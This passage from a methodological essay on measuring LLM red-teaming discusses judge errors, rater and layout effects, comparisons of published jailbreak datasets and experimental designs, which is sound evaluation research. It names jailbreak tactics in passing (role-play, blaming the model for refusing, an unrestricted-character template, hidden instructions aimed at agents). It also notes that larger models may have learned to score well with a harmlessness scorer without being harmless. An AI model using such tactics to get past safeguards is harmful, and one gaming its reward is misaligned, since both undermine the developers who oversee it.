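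These two judges made different kinds of mistakes. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 successful attacks on Llama-3 that asked for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation received each reply without the request, and 32 of the Llama-3 replies it wrongly flagged appear to be refusals, mostly of requests for help with bombs or other weapons. It also has no category for misinformation, the subject of 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed.

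A judge can also get the right total by making mistakes that cancel out. GPT-4o with a five-point scale and no criteria accepted 48 replies, as many as the human annotator, but a third of them were wrong. The success rate also depended on the cutoff, falling from 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted to 1.3% when only the top score did.

The human labels come from one person, who wrote the criterion after a trial run, so some of the "mistakes" are differences of opinion about harm. For weapons, any reply that offered steps counted as a success, even if the steps wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if it could cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and no human red-teamers took part. When Wan and colleagues compared GCG with a much stronger attack, all eight judges gave the stronger attack a higher success rate, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice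 of judge therefore matters most when failures are rare or the difference between models is small. Both are likely when a developer compares two well-defended models.

False successes, where a judge marks a harmless reply as harmful, can pile up when an attacker makes many attempts. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an AI judge had marked as harmful and considered only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to be wrong. The same can happen with a persistent person. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, there is a 64% chance that it will do so at least once in 50 harmless replies.

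The researchers also conclude that AI judges do little better than chance. This is too pessimistic about AI judges in general, because the sample contained only replies that one judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. Wan and colleagues judged every reply, and all eight of their judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must measure the same thing (*conceptual coherence*) and measure it accurately (*measurement validity*). A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another would fail the first requirement, even if it counted every death correctly. To meet this requirement, a red-teaming study has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals it covers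 and the conditions of the attack, including the number of tries.

Repeated tries can make a simple attack look as effective as a sophisticated one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without disguising them, and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods against the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition alone may explain much of the jailbreak's success.

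Judges make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of replying safely that two judges often marked as harmful. The judges rarely made this error with other models.

Comparisons between interfaces could have the same problem. Suppose a hint card leads more people to try role-play. The target model will then write more fiction, and a judge that often misclassifies fiction will make more mistakes on the results from the group with the card. Part of the card's measured effect would then be judging error. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge separately for each target model and attack method, and an experiment on red-teaming tools should also check it for each version of the interface. This matters little if the organiser only wants examples of failures and won't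 compare rates.

### Raters from the group concerned

People also disagree about harm, and who they are can affect their answers. In the STAR exercise, Weidinger and colleagues assigned each red-teamer a rule to break and sometimes a demographic group to target. They tried to have members of the targeted group rate the conversations, and medical professionals and fact-checkers rated conversations in their own fields. For hate speech and stereotypes, 62% of the conversations had raters from the targeted group, so these could be compared with the rest.

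| Share of ratings that found the rule broken | Raters from the group | Other raters | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below .01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | .37 |

Only the difference for hate speech is significant. For both rules together, the paper gives 45% for raters from the group, but for other raters it gives 39% in one place and 30% in another. Neither of those two figures fits with the 41% given for each rule separately, so the size of the combined effect is uncertain. The comparison also doesn't seem to have been randomised.

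The raters differed in how often they objected and in what they objected to. Members of the targeted group were more likely to object to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Other raters seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Choosing raters from the targeted group can therefore change which failures appear in the results, even when the total hardly changes.

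Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken" and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. Weidinger and colleagues report that these arbitrators usually weighed both arguments rather than simply picking a side. They often identified the point in dispute, such as whether a fictional story can promote hatred.

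Under this procedure, ratings of "probably broken" and "probably not broken" don't trigger arbitration because they are only one point apart, even though only one of them counts as a failure. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .50 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance). It was .47 when the researchers reduced the scale to broken or not broken. They don't report how often arbitration changed the outcome.

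In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, two raters disagreed about 143 of 525 items. Of the items they agreed on, they judged 17.5% harmful. Another rater settled the disputes and judged 57 of the 143 harmful, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. Disputed items were more than twice as likely as the others to be judged harmful, so a team that discards them would understate the rate of harm. But the overall rate depends heavily on one rater. It would have been about 13% if that rater had judged every disputed item safe, and 40% if the rater had judged them all harmful.

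### Five layouts for one labelling task

The layout of a rating screen can change the results even when the raters are similar and the material is identical. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five versions of a task. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. Nearly every tweet received three labels in each version.

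| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

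People found a quarter more hate speech when they first went through all the tweets looking only for it than when they saw the labels for hate speech and offensive language on one screen. With both labels on one screen, some people may tick one box and move on, or treat the two as alternatives. People who go through the tweets twice may get tired, which could explain why they marked offensive language less often when it came second. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

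The researchers then trained language models to recognise hate speech and offensive language, using labels from one layout at a time, and tested each model on labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) ranged from 77.2% for models trained on one-screen labels to 80.2% for the best alternative. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. These differences are modest, but scores also depended on which layout supplied the test labels. A developer could therefore see a safety classifier improve or get worse after changing only the rating screen.

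This is strong evidence that layout affects labels, but the raters were labelling other people's tweets, not judging their own attacks. A red-teamer who wants credit for a success may be less likely to leave a box unticked. AI judges may have the same problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) concludes that AI models' labels also depend on task design, based on an experiment in which seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs.

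A report form that lists every type of harm on one screen will probably record fewer failures of each type than a form that asks about them one by one. Asking separately takes longer, so an organiser could use the single-screen form for everyone and the longer one for a random sample. Comparing the results would show roughly how many failures the single-screen form misses.

### Which losses relabelling can repair

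Some failures are missing from the results because a judge called them harmless or someone put them in the wrong category. If the transcript exists, someone can reread it and correct the label. The tool never recorded other failures, often because nobody tried to cause them, and changing the definitions or the judge can't recover those.

The DEF CON log makes many corrections possible. Someone could still count the results for Farley's unfinished report, and some failures may need to be reclassified. While reading the reports, the judges discovered that OLMo's safety filter, WildGuard, was set more permissively than they expected. When it detected a harmful request, it told OLMo to refuse but didn't block the answer. A weakness that a participant attributed to the model could therefore be a fault in how the organisers had connected the filter. But the log can't show what people would have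 found in Japanese or Korean on the second day if the rules had allowed it. Relabelling Anthropic's 2022 transcripts also can't make them a test of harmful code, because the researchers saw no attacks of that kind.

Researchers can relabel replies without rereading all of them. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, 122 of the 1,040 replies were accepted by at least one of the eight judges. These include at least 45 of the 48 that the human annotator counted as successes, since Llama Guard 3 alone found 45. Reading 12% of the replies would therefore have recovered nearly all of these successes. This works only if the judges miss different successes, so it makes sense to also read a random sample of the replies they all rejected.

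An organiser should keep the full transcripts, every rater's original score and the version of the form, as well as the final verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't enough to reanalyse the comparison they were studying. STAR kept the ratings from both raters and the arbitrator, so later researchers can apply a different rule for settling disputes. Researchers who have only the accepted reports can remove false alarms but can't recover the failures that the judges missed.

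## What published red-teaming datasets show when compared

Several organisations have published transcripts from red-teaming exercises, and researchers have collected attacks that ordinary users tried on public chatbots. These collections come from different tools, and some of the data clearly reflect the interface used. But other influences can produce very similar patterns, so differences between the collections may not be due to the tools.

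### Whose attacks are in Anthropic's data

The 38,961 attempts in Anthropic's 2022 dataset are spread very unevenly across models and people. Ganguli and colleagues directed 17,739 of them (46%) at one model, the largest of those given fourteen examples of good behaviour to imitate. They needed many pairs of replies from this model to train their harmlessness scorer. Each of the other eleven models received between 1,151 and 3,081 attempts.

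The dataset's overall failure rate would therefore depend heavily on this one model. If it failed in 40% of attempts and every other model failed in 20%, the pooled rate would be 29%. With the same number of attempts on each of the twelve models, the rate would be 22%.

The workers contributed just as unevenly. About 50 of the 324 wrote roughly 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. By a standard measure of concentration (one divided by the sum of the squared shares), the dataset's authorship is at most as varied as if 77 people had contributed equally.

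Some of the patterns could therefore reflect the habits of very few people. For example, the researchers found a cluster of 916 attempts to get personal information, such as addresses and identity numbers. Two typical members of the busy group could have written them all. The public data include an anonymous number for each worker, so anyone can check this, or count workers instead of attempts for each type of attack. Anthropic also filtered out possible personal data before releasing the transcripts, so some of the most successful attempts in the personal-information cluster may be missing from the public version.

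Ganguli and colleagues estimated that some workers were also much better than others at eliciting harmful replies. The main differences between models remained after they adjusted for this. How the workers' backgrounds affected their choice of topics is harder to tell, because only 115 answered a demographic survey. Of those, one identified as Hispanic and none gave an age under 25. A crowd like this might well overlook failures that mostly affect teenagers.

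### Which patterns match the instructions

In the sample of 1,000 attempts that reviewers tagged by topic, the five most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating) and bullying.

Most of these are close to the four example topics in the instructions, and the examples probably had some influence. But offensive output was also attracting a lot of public attention at the time, so workers might have tried to elicit it anyway. Anthropic didn't run the task without examples, so these explanations can't be separated using the data.

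Other attempts had little to do with the examples. Besides the cluster on personal information, the researchers found small clusters on animal abuse and on subtle misinformation, and reviewers often had to use the tag "Other". At least some workers seem to have made up their own topics, as they were invited to do.

Anthropic asked workers to be creative and discouraged them from fishing for swear words, but some wrote a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and reused it with one target after another. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, which rewarded finishing quickly. If they are right, the tool shaped these attacks too, through its reward rule rather than its examples.

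The success rates are somewhat better evidence about the models. Requests for advice on committing violence seemed to work more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. Among the five common tags, attacks tagged as unethical behaviour had a relatively high success rate, perhaps because they are more subtle. Nothing in the interface obviously explains these differences, although workers could have produced part of them by judging success more strictly for insults.

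### Two measures of success that share a source

Workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful. Most ratings were near the ends of the scale, so workers treated success as almost a yes-or-no question. The automated harmlessness scores varied more smoothly. The two measures were correlated, but attempts with the same self-rating had very different automated scores.

Three reviewers also rated the sample of 1,000. Agreement on the five-point scale among all four raters (the reviewers and the worker who made the attempt) was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the workers' self-ratings. The raters seem to have disagreed more about how successful an attack was than about whether it worked.

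The automated score can't settle such disagreements neutrally, because the scoring model learned from the same workers' choices between replies. It largely reproduces their judgments of which reply was more harmful, with extra weight on the opinions of the busiest workers.

This may help explain why, as the models trained with human feedback grew larger, they became harder to break according to the automated score but not according to the workers' ratings. Anthropic had trained those models to get high scores from the same model that produced the automated score. The larger ones may have learned to write responses that it scores highly, which are not always harmless.

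The length of a conversation matters too, because Ganguli and colleagues scored each one by its most harmful reply. If reply scores were independent and normally distributed, the worst of four would on average be about one standard deviation worse than a single reply. They got similar results when they averaged the reply scores instead, so using the worst reply probably didn't distort their comparison of models. It would be a bigger problem in a comparison with a dataset of much longer conversations.

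### Longer conversations with weaker chatbots

Meta's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, from the exercise that capped messages at 30 words, contains 5,784 conversations of about 14 messages each, with the chatbot writing half the messages (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*). After each chatbot reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe by guessing what share of the population would object to it. Three other people then checked the labels.

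The published counts imply that about 24% of the chatbots' replies were offensive, but 79% of conversations contained at least one offensive reply. Either figure could appear in a summary as the attack success rate. The 35% from Anthropic's workers is not comparable with these figures because those workers rated whole conversations, which were usually much shorter.

A stopping rule can also leave a pattern in the data. Google instructed people attacking its LaMDA chatbot to stop after five exchanges if they had already received an unsafe reply, and otherwise to continue for up to ten (instructions reproduced in *LaMDA*, 2022). Under this rule, the attacks in the shortest conversations all succeeded, so a researcher who didn't know about the rule might conclude that quick attacks work best.

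Meta told workers to avoid clearly offensive wording, yet 84% of the conversations contain at least one offensive message from the worker. Workers seem to have followed the instruction by being offensive in less obvious ways, relying more on hate speech and other offence that they could express indirectly than on swearing or personal attacks. Chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and 12.9% of harmless ones. A stricter ban on offensive messages might therefore have reduced recorded failures, although the difference may partly reflect workers being ruder to chatbots that were already behaving badly.

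Xu and colleagues report how often each of ten chatbots gave offensive replies, but advise against using these figures to rank the chatbots because workers' skill and experience varied during data collection. The basic chatbot gave offensive replies 29% of the time, while a version trained to use fewer gendered words did so 40% of the time. When the researchers later gave both versions the same pieces of conversation to continue, people judged about 55% of the replies from each to be acceptable, so much of the earlier difference probably came from who attacked each chatbot and when.

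A fixed test like this is fairer, but it probes less deeply because nobody can adapt an attack to the chatbot's last reply. It can also be biased for or against the models that people attacked when writing the test, depending on how specific the attacks are to those models.

### Attacks by ordinary users

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes attacks from people who had not been asked to red-team. The researchers took about 16,850 prompts that seemed to be attacks from two large public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then used GPT-4 to look for known and new tactics in the rest. The less familiar tactics included opening with a content warning, blaming the model for refusing, and disguising a harmful request as a joke.

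The users' prompts averaged 6.3 tactics each, compared with 1.8 in a sample of 500 from Anthropic's data. The researchers conclude that existing safety-training data aren't adversarial enough. Anthropic's interface may also have led people to write plain attacks, but there are at least three other possible explanations for the difference.

About 70% of Anthropic's attempts were on models with little or no safety training. Attackers don't need to combine several tricks when a direct question already gets a harmful answer. Anthropic's workers could also build up an attack over several turns, while the user prompts all come from single-turn conversations. The user collection includes only prompts that got a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model, so it leaves out many of the simpler attempts that failed.

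The number of distinct tactics is even harder to compare. The researchers found 5,688 among the user prompts and 66 in Anthropic's sample, but the user collection has 34 times as many prompts. Dividing by the number of prompts doesn't correct for this, because tactics repeat more often as a collection grows. A fair comparison would use samples of the same size that had passed the same filter.

Collections of user prompts also differ. The published totals imply that only about 740 of the 5,688 tactics appeared in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. This could be because the sites had different users and models, or because each collection is still too small to include most of the rare tactics. *WildChat* (2024) supports the idea that the users differed, since OpenAI's moderation software flagged a larger share of messages as toxic in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

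The same software selected the conversations that *WildTeaming at Scale* considered. Wan and colleagues found, when comparing automated judges, that it has no category for misinformation, so attempts to get fake news had little chance of entering the collection unless the software flagged them for something else. Although the users had no instructions, the researchers' filter still affected which of their attacks got into the dataset.

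*WildTeaming at Scale* also offers a useful way to measure variety. The researchers gave each AI attacker 30 tries at each harmful request in a set. They measured how often each attacker found at least one successful attack, at least two different ones, and so on up to five, then averaged the five rates. Software compared the attacks' meanings, and two attacks counted as different if their meanings were far enough apart.

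| AI attacker against Vicuna, an old open model | Usual success rate | Average for finding one to five different attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With tactics from users | 93.1% | 88.1% |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% |

An attacker that always found exactly one successful attack would score 20% in the last column, so AutoDAN almost never found a second. This isn't visible in the usual success rate. These simulations don't show whether a list of user tactics would help people in the same way, but an organiser could apply the measure to human red-teamers without changing their task.

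A newer study, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), argues that the complexity of users' attacks is limited. This needn't conflict with the high number of tactics per prompt, since someone can combine familiar tactics without writing anything complicated. The two studies aren't fully independent, because both draw on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

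Newer data from assigned tasks have a different problem, which is that changing even one task might change which technique appears most effective. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes 1,364 conversations by 48 master's students, who worked in two-hour sessions on nine tasks, such as extracting a secret word. The technique that students most often used on its own was putting the request in a harmless-looking context. At least 36 of them tried it, and it was the only technique that succeeded at least once on every task. But one task was much easier than the rest, with a success rate of 48%, and this distorted the comparison between techniques. With that task left out, the most effective combination of techniques, which included a well-known template for an unrestricted character, succeeded 31.8% of the time.

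### What people try without instructions

In the winter of 2022–23, Inie and colleagues interviewed people who had mostly attacked models on their own initiative. They sorted the interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. One strategy was role-play, which was missing from Anthropic's data. Others included writing a request in computer code, inventing a world with different rules, and asking the model to suggest an attack. Some methods involve several steps, such as starting with a small request and gradually asking for more.

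The interviewees also had different priorities from the crowdworkers. Several doubted that offensive language was the most serious problem. They most often raised misinformation, automated hacking and attacks on other systems that take instructions in ordinary language, though the interviewers hadn't asked directly about harms.

The interviewees may have looked for more serious failures because nobody gave them a tool, but any of three other differences could also explain their more elaborate methods. Many were software engineers or AI researchers, who would naturally think of hacking. Most hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, while Anthropic's workers could finish at least ten conversations in an hour. The release of ChatGPT had also changed what people were attacking.

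Interfaces also influenced the interviewees. Two of their techniques depended on the tool's controls: pressing a button that generates a new reply to the same message, and raising the setting that controls how random the replies are. One interviewee described people who generated 100 replies to a prompt, got 12 toxic ones and concluded that the model was "12% toxic". That figure describes only one prompt, which they had probably kept because it worked.

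People in the online community adapted each other's prompts, and some made a game of certain requests, such as a drug recipe or instructions for raising the dead. These popular goals probably worked much like the example topics in a set of instructions. Attention on social media also gave people a reason to look for output that would be funny or shocking in a screenshot, and about 100,000 people saw one interviewee's post. A failure that takes twenty messages to explain is unlikely to spread in the same way.

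### What dataset makers leave out

Of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Those who reused data often adopted its definition of harm too. One participant used a classifier based on Meta's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data to judge whether replies were offensive, and acknowledged inheriting that project's definition of toxicity. Meta's instructions to its crowdworkers can therefore affect results years later, when other people test other models.

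Reuse also makes the evidence look more independent than it is. Datasets that share a source tend to contain the same types of failure, regardless of the model. A single dataset can also be repetitive. One participant described a collection of more than 100 harmful actions, most of them rewordings of the same one. Another participant focused on illegal requests because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. That choice is reasonable, but the resulting dataset can't show that illegal requests are more common or more dangerous.

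The interviewers argue that red-teaming researchers tend to overlook the context in which people use a model, the type of interaction and the user. Twenty of the 22 participants saw red-teaming mainly as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts. This view encourages them to look for as many successful attacks as possible without asking whom a reply would harm. None of the participants had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computer science.

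Some participants noticed the problem themselves. One asked a model whether long hours on a phone would damage a person's eyesight. The model gave a harsh, sarcastic warning about going blind in English, but dismissed the worry in Chinese. Another participant had trouble deciding whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. A dataset that records only the prompt, the reply and a label for harm loses these distinctions. If it doesn't record who the user is supposed to be, a developer can't use it to find out whether a model is safe for children.

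Fifteen of the participants were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are a better guide to public research datasets than to companies' private data. Companies may know more about their users, but the interviews in *Organization Matters* suggest that few red teams use this knowledge.

### Why the differences between datasets can't isolate the tool

The table puts the main collections beside a 2026 dataset from a Gray Swan contest on hidden instructions.

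| Dataset and year | Target models | Participants and reward | Instructions | Length | Main failures sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Xu and colleagues, 2020 | Ten small chatbots | Paid crowdworkers | Provoke unsafe replies | About 14 messages | Offensive language |
| Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Twelve early assistants | 324 crowdworkers, mostly flat pay per task | Provoke harmful replies, with four example topics | Mostly one to four turns | Discrimination, hate speech, violence |
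| *WildTeaming at Scale*, 2024 | Public chatbots | Ordinary users, no reward | None | One turn | Anything that moderation software flagged |
| *Guarding the Guardrails*, 2025 | Chat models with set restrictions | 48 master's students | Nine assigned tasks | Several turns | Harmful content, secret words, hidden instructions |
| Gray Swan, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026 | 13 models acting as agents | 464 contestants, $40,000 in prizes | Hide instructions where an agent will read them | Not a chat | Agents obeying the hidden instructions |

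Any two rows differ in several ways at once. Meta's workers mostly looked for offensive language, while many of Anthropic's asked for help with crimes. The instructions could easily explain this, since only Anthropic's suggested asking for illegal help, but so could the models. Meta's chatbots were much less capable and probably couldn't have given useful criminal advice. Even with Anthropic's instructions, Meta's workers might have tried a few such requests, got nonsense and gone back to looking for offensive language.

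The exercises also had different purposes. Meta wanted examples for training software to recognise offensive language, while Anthropic wanted pairs of replies for training a harmlessness scorer. Organisations choose instructions, workers and pay to suit their purpose, so these features tend to vary together.

Statistical adjustment can't separate the effects of the features that differ between these datasets. With five datasets, an analysis can estimate at most four effects besides the overall average, and the table shows more than four differing features. Adding datasets would help only if some of them combined the features in new ways, such as pairing an old model with a modern contest's prizes.

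Published datasets are also a selected group. Ganguli and colleagues point out that most organisations have strong incentives not to share their findings, and they worried that people would pick out nasty examples to embarrass Anthropic. Organisations may be less likely to publish exercises that found something especially dangerous or embarrassing. If so, a comparison of published data would understate those failures, whatever tools the red-teamers used.

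### Comparing models within one dataset

Comparisons within Anthropic's dataset avoid most of these problems, because workers attacked randomly assigned models through the same tool. Some models were attacked more often than others, but this doesn't bias the comparison if the rate is calculated separately for each model. The estimates are less precise for models with fewer attempts.

The assignment can't have been completely random over time. Anthropic needed data from attacks on the earlier models to train the harmlessness scorer it used to build the two safer kinds of model, so at least some of those attacks must have come first. By the time the safer models were available, some workers had more practice, and Anthropic may have revised the interface.

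The researchers adjusted for each worker's average skill, but this doesn't account for improvement with practice. If workers did improve, the safer models faced better attackers and would have looked less safe than they were. That would make the good results for the models with filtered replies more convincing. Changes to the interface could have affected the results in either direction.

Because all the red-teamers used the same tool, random assignment also can't show how the models would have ranked with a different one. An interface that suggested role-play, which the crowd didn't try, might have made the model trained with human feedback look much worse. It might have barely changed the results for a plain language model, which needed less persuasion to misbehave.

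## Measuring how much of a result comes from the tool

To separate the tool's effect from the model's, an experiment has to vary both. A *crossed* design pairs every tool with every model, so two tools and three models give six combinations. Researchers randomly assign red-teamers to these combinations, keep everything else the same, and have judges score the transcripts without knowing which tool produced them.

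### Splitting the variation

A simple model of one person's attack success rate, with one tool and one target model, is:

**y = μ + T + M + P + TM + e**

- *μ* is the average over the whole experiment.
- *T* is the tool's main effect, the amount it adds or subtracts whatever the model.
- *M* is the model's main effect, the amount by which it is easier or harder to break than average.
- *P* is the person's general skill.
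- *TM* is the tool-by-model interaction, the extra amount that appears only when people use a particular tool on a particular model.
- *e* is everything else, including luck and any tool that suits one person better than another.

If these terms are independent, their variances add up:

**Var(y) = Var(T) + Var(M) + Var(P) + Var(TM) + Var(e)**

Dividing each variance by Var(y) gives that term's share of the variation. In an invented example, tool B can raise the average success rate by eight points in two quite different ways:

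| | Model X | Model Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Tool B, main effect only | 18% | 28% | 23% |
| Tool B, with an interaction | 26% | 20% | 23% |

If the tool has only a main effect, tool B adds eight points to both models, and Y still looks easier to break. If there is also an interaction, tool B adds 16 points to X and nothing to Y, so X now looks easier to break. The tool's main effect has a variance of 16 in both cases (each tool's average is four points above or below the overall average, and four squared is 16). With the interaction, the models' variance falls from 25 to 1, and the interaction itself has a variance of 16.

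If the tool has only a main effect, a developer can still use the results to choose between X and Y, provided people attack both models with the same tool. But the choice of tool matters to a developer who won't release a model with an attack success rate above 15%, because X passes with tool A and fails with tool B. An interaction can change the gap between the models without reversing their ranking. If tool B had added 12 points to X and four to Y, Y would still look worse, by two points instead of ten.

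Whether a small interaction appears can depend on the scale. In the "main effect only" row, both increases are 8 percentage points, but going from 10% to 18% roughly doubles the odds of success, while going from 20% to 28% multiplies them by about 1.6. The row therefore shows no interaction in percentage points but does show one in odds. If a ranking reverses, it reverses on both scales.

The shares also depend on which tools and models the researchers include. If they pick two nearly identical models, the tool will seem to matter a lot by comparison. The variances that Feffer and colleagues estimated in their simulation apply to five open models and five instruction templates. An experiment with two tools can measure the difference between those two, but it provides little evidence of how much tools vary in general.

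### People, order and an example from software testing

Differences in skill among red-teamers make the tool's main effect hard to detect. If individual success rates have a standard deviation of ten points, an experiment needs about 25 people per tool for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point difference. The interaction between tool and model can be easier to detect if each person attacks both models, because general skill raises a person's success rate on both and largely cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

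A study needs fewer participants if each person uses both tools, but someone who has seen a hint card can't forget it. If a tool gives people ideas, each person should use only one tool. For something like the number of replies on the screen, people could probably use both versions in random order.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) describes a similar experiment, in which 32 professional programmers and 42 students looked for faults in small programs. They used three techniques: reading the code, trying inputs chosen from the program's specification (functional testing), and trying inputs chosen to run every line of code (structural testing). Each person used all three techniques, each on a different program. The researchers randomised the order of the techniques and had everyone in a group test the same program on the same day, in case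 people discussed it between sessions.

Their statistical model included terms for technique, program, level of expertise, individual tester and the interactions. The professionals found about 1.2 more faults per program with code reading than with the other two techniques on average, and 1.1 more with functional testing than with structural testing. In one of the two student groups, the technique made no significant difference. Few interactions were significant, though in that group code reading worked especially well on a text-formatting program.

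The techniques also found different kinds of faults. Code reading was best at finding faults in how parts of a program fit together, while functional testing was best at finding faults that sent the program down the wrong path. A red-teaming experiment should therefore analyse each type of failure separately, since two tools could have the same overall success rate and still find different failures.

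Basili and Selby also measured something close to *r*, the chance that a person notices and reports a failure. People who ran the programs reported 70% of the faults that were visible in their own test output. A red-teaming experiment could estimate *r* by having experts reread a random sample of the transcripts.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a crossed experiment of this kind on human red-teamers. Several studies contain parts of one. Ganguli and colleagues varied only the model, Bartolo and colleagues varied only the version of a question-writing tool, and Deng and colleagues gave everyone the same three set-ups in the same order. Feffer and colleagues crossed instructions with models, but their attackers were AI models, and they hope the work will motivate studies of people. The tool's share of the variation in human red-teaming is therefore unknown, as is how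 often a different tool would reverse a ranking.

### Estimating what both tools missed

Basili and Selby had a list of all 34 faults in their programs, so they could calculate what each person missed. No such list exists for a language model. Testers' own estimates of how much they found are a poor substitute, at least when they work as red-teamers usually do, by trying inputs without seeing inside the system. The professionals who read code estimated the share of faults they had found fairly well (a correlation of .79 with the true share), but the estimates of functional testers, who work this way, had no significant relationship with the true share.

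The overlap between two tools offers another way to estimate the total. Suppose that red-teamers with tool A find 60 distinct failures, that a separate group with tool B finds 50, and that 20 failures appear on both lists. Together they have found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90. Tool B's group found 20 of tool A's 60 failures, or a third. If they also found a third of all the failures that exist, their 50 failures imply a total of 150:

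**estimated total = (found with A × found with B) / found with both = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150**

This method is *capture–recapture*, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many reappear in a later catch. On these numbers, an estimated 60 failures remain undiscovered, but the estimate is imprecise even when the method's assumptions hold. A version adjusted for small samples, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses to count patients, gives 147 failures in total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 109 to 186.

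*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four assumptions behind the two-sample method. Applied to red-teaming, they are:

- the set of possible failures stays the same, so the developer can't update the model between the two exercises;
- the organiser correctly identifies which failures on the two lists are the same;
- finding a failure with one tool makes it neither more nor less likely that people find it with the other;
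- every failure is equally easy to find with a given tool.

The last two assumptions are the least plausible. Some failures are easy to find with any tool, so both groups tend to find them, which inflates the overlap. Suppose there are 25 easy failures and 300 hard ones. Each group finds 20 of the easy failures, with 16 in common. The first group finds 40 of the hard ones and the second finds 30, with four in common. The lists again contain 60 and 50 failures with 20 shared, so the estimate is still 150, but the true total is 325.

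Tools that steer people toward different failures cause the opposite error. Suppose there are 120 failures, 60 about insults and 60 about medicine. Tool A leads people to 45 of the insult failures and 15 of the medical ones, while tool B leads people to 15 of the insult failures and 35 of the medical ones. If discoveries are independent within each topic, about 11 insult failures and 9 medical failures will be found with both tools.

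| Situation | Found with A | Found with B | Found with both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures equally easy, tools independent | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 150 |
| A few easy failures and many hard ones | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 325 |
| Tools steer people to different topics | 60 | 50 | 20 | 150 | 120 |

The three counts don't distinguish these situations. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* explains that researchers need a third source to test whether two sources are independent.

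*Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* shows how a third source can help. Two lists of breast cancer cases, one from medical team meetings and one from a screening programme, gave an estimated total of 958 cases. Comparison with a third list showed that a case on one of the first two was less likely than usual to be on the other, much like failures found with tools that steer people toward different problems. Merging the first two lists and comparing the result with the third lowered the estimate to about 803. A red-team organiser could add a third group with a different tool, although that tool might bring its own dependence.

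False reports also inflate the estimate, because two groups rarely make the same mistake. If ten failures on each list are false and none of those is shared, the real counts are 50 and 40, and the estimate drops from 150 to 100. Matching decisions have an equally large effect. A strict organiser who counts only ten of the 20 shared failures as the same would estimate 300, while a lenient one who matches 30 would estimate 100. Whoever matches the reports should do so before seeing which tool each came from.

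The method also misses failures that neither tool lets people reach. If both tools accept only English, the estimate leaves out failures that occur only in Japanese, even if the organiser has checked the other assumptions.

### Comparing with two groups on the same tool

In the example, the two lists share 20 of 90 failures, or 22%. Two groups with the same tool could easily share no more than that, so the low overlap is not good evidence that the tools matter a great deal. Suppose there are 150 equally easy failures and each group has an independent 40% chance of finding each one. Each group would find 60 on average. They would share 24 of the 96 found by either group, or 25%, so chance alone would explain nearly all of the disagreement.

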